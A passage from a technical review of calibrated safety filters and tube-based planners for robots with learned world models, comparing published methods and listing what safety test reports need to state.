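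It also doesn't cover a predicate read $k$ steps into a rollout. The error at depth 15 can't be measured until 15 steps later, so a filter that adjusted a separate radius for that depth would react late. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and doesn't guarantee safety. They add that if the calibration data doesn't include the filter's recovery actions, the calibration may no longer apply once the filter intervenes.

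Its practical results are better than the bound suggests. In the slippery-patch simulation, the prediction error rose sharply when the car reached the patch, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement was about the same inside and outside the patch.

The comparison is closer in their simulated arm task, placing a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the unaltered world model, Cao and Bansal's filter failed least often. When they delayed the images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe failed least often but frequently left the task unfinished, while their own filter completed it most often. On the real arm, their filter and UNISafe prevented many failures when the tomato was jerked out of the dustpan, and the two other filters prevented few. These robot tests replayed recorded actions, so they couldn't show whether UNISafe would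 also have left that task unfinished.

### A region around the whole plan

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the calibrated region to several steps. Its planner surrounds the predicted path with a tube of latents that the robot might reach, given prediction errors. It accepts a plan only if a constraint classifier with its own conformal threshold rates the whole tube as safe.

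They calibrate the size of one-step errors and divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $T$ steps of the plan. A feedback controller limits how far the errors can spread. If all assumptions hold, the encoded latents stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The classifier then only has to be right on encoded latents, the kind Nath and colleagues trained and calibrated it on, so the method doesn't need a probe that works on imagined latents.

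The guarantee requires the following:

- The one-step errors during the planner's own runs have to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues calibrated on the same expert recordings that they used to train the models, so the errors in use may be larger.
- The error regions at the states the robot really reaches have to fit inside those computed along the planned path.
- The controller has to keep the errors within the tube. The proof assumes a linear approximation of the learned dynamics and adds no allowance for the error of that approximation.

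The theorem covers the latent path, not the physical constraint, so a reader has to allow separately for the classifier's misses. The classifier was calibrated on images of sampled configurations that violated the constraint, but the planner may steer toward the particular states that the classifier misjudges.

The chosen error levels were 0.1 for a reaching task, 0.4 for moving a rope over an obstacle and 0.1 for carrying a cube below a height limit. If these apply to whole plans, as in the theorem, the guarantee for the rope task is only 60% even under ideal assumptions. This guarantee covers one ten-step plan, but the robot replans throughout a longer run.

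The measured results were much better. The planner satisfied the constraint in all runs of the reaching and rope tasks and in 94% of the cube runs. With the constraint but no tube, it did so in 100% of the reaching runs, 69% of the rope runs and 31% of the cube runs. With 35 runs per task, a perfect record is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 8% at 95% confidence. The experiments are good evidence that the tube helps, but they don't confirm the stated probabilities.

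### What a test report has to state

A miss rate means little without the conditions under which the tester measured it. To judge a threshold, a reader needs to know:

1. **The predicate and its labels.** The report should define "unsafe", state whether the labels describe real outcomes, and give the period after the action that they cover.
2. **The system.** This includes the checkpoint of the world model, the probe, the threshold, the rollout depth and the number of rollouts behind each decision.
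3. **The source of the plans.** The starts and actions may come from recordings, random sampling or the planner itself. If the planner searches, the report should give the number of candidates and whether it could use the verifier's scores.
4. **The number of independent hazards.** Calibration hazards and final test hazards need separate counts, with the misses for each depth and each important type of hazard.
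5. **The meaning of the rate.** An average over possible calibrations is a weaker claim than an upper limit for the threshold in use, which also needs a confidence level.
6. **The refusals.** The report should give the share of safe plans rejected at this threshold and how often the robot still completes its task.
7. **The assumptions that nobody has tested.** Examples are that new roads resemble the old ones, or that the filter's interventions don't lead to new kinds of states.

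The report should also state how common hazards are, because this affects what share of accepted plans are unsafe. With a 2% miss rate, that share can be higher or lower than 2%. In the maze data, 17% of random actions were hazards. The filter on the planner's latent accepted 1.8% of the hazards and about 70% of the safe actions, so roughly 0.5% of the actions it accepted were unsafe. If half of all proposed actions were hazards and the filter's acceptance rates stayed the same, about 2.5% of accepted actions would be unsafe.
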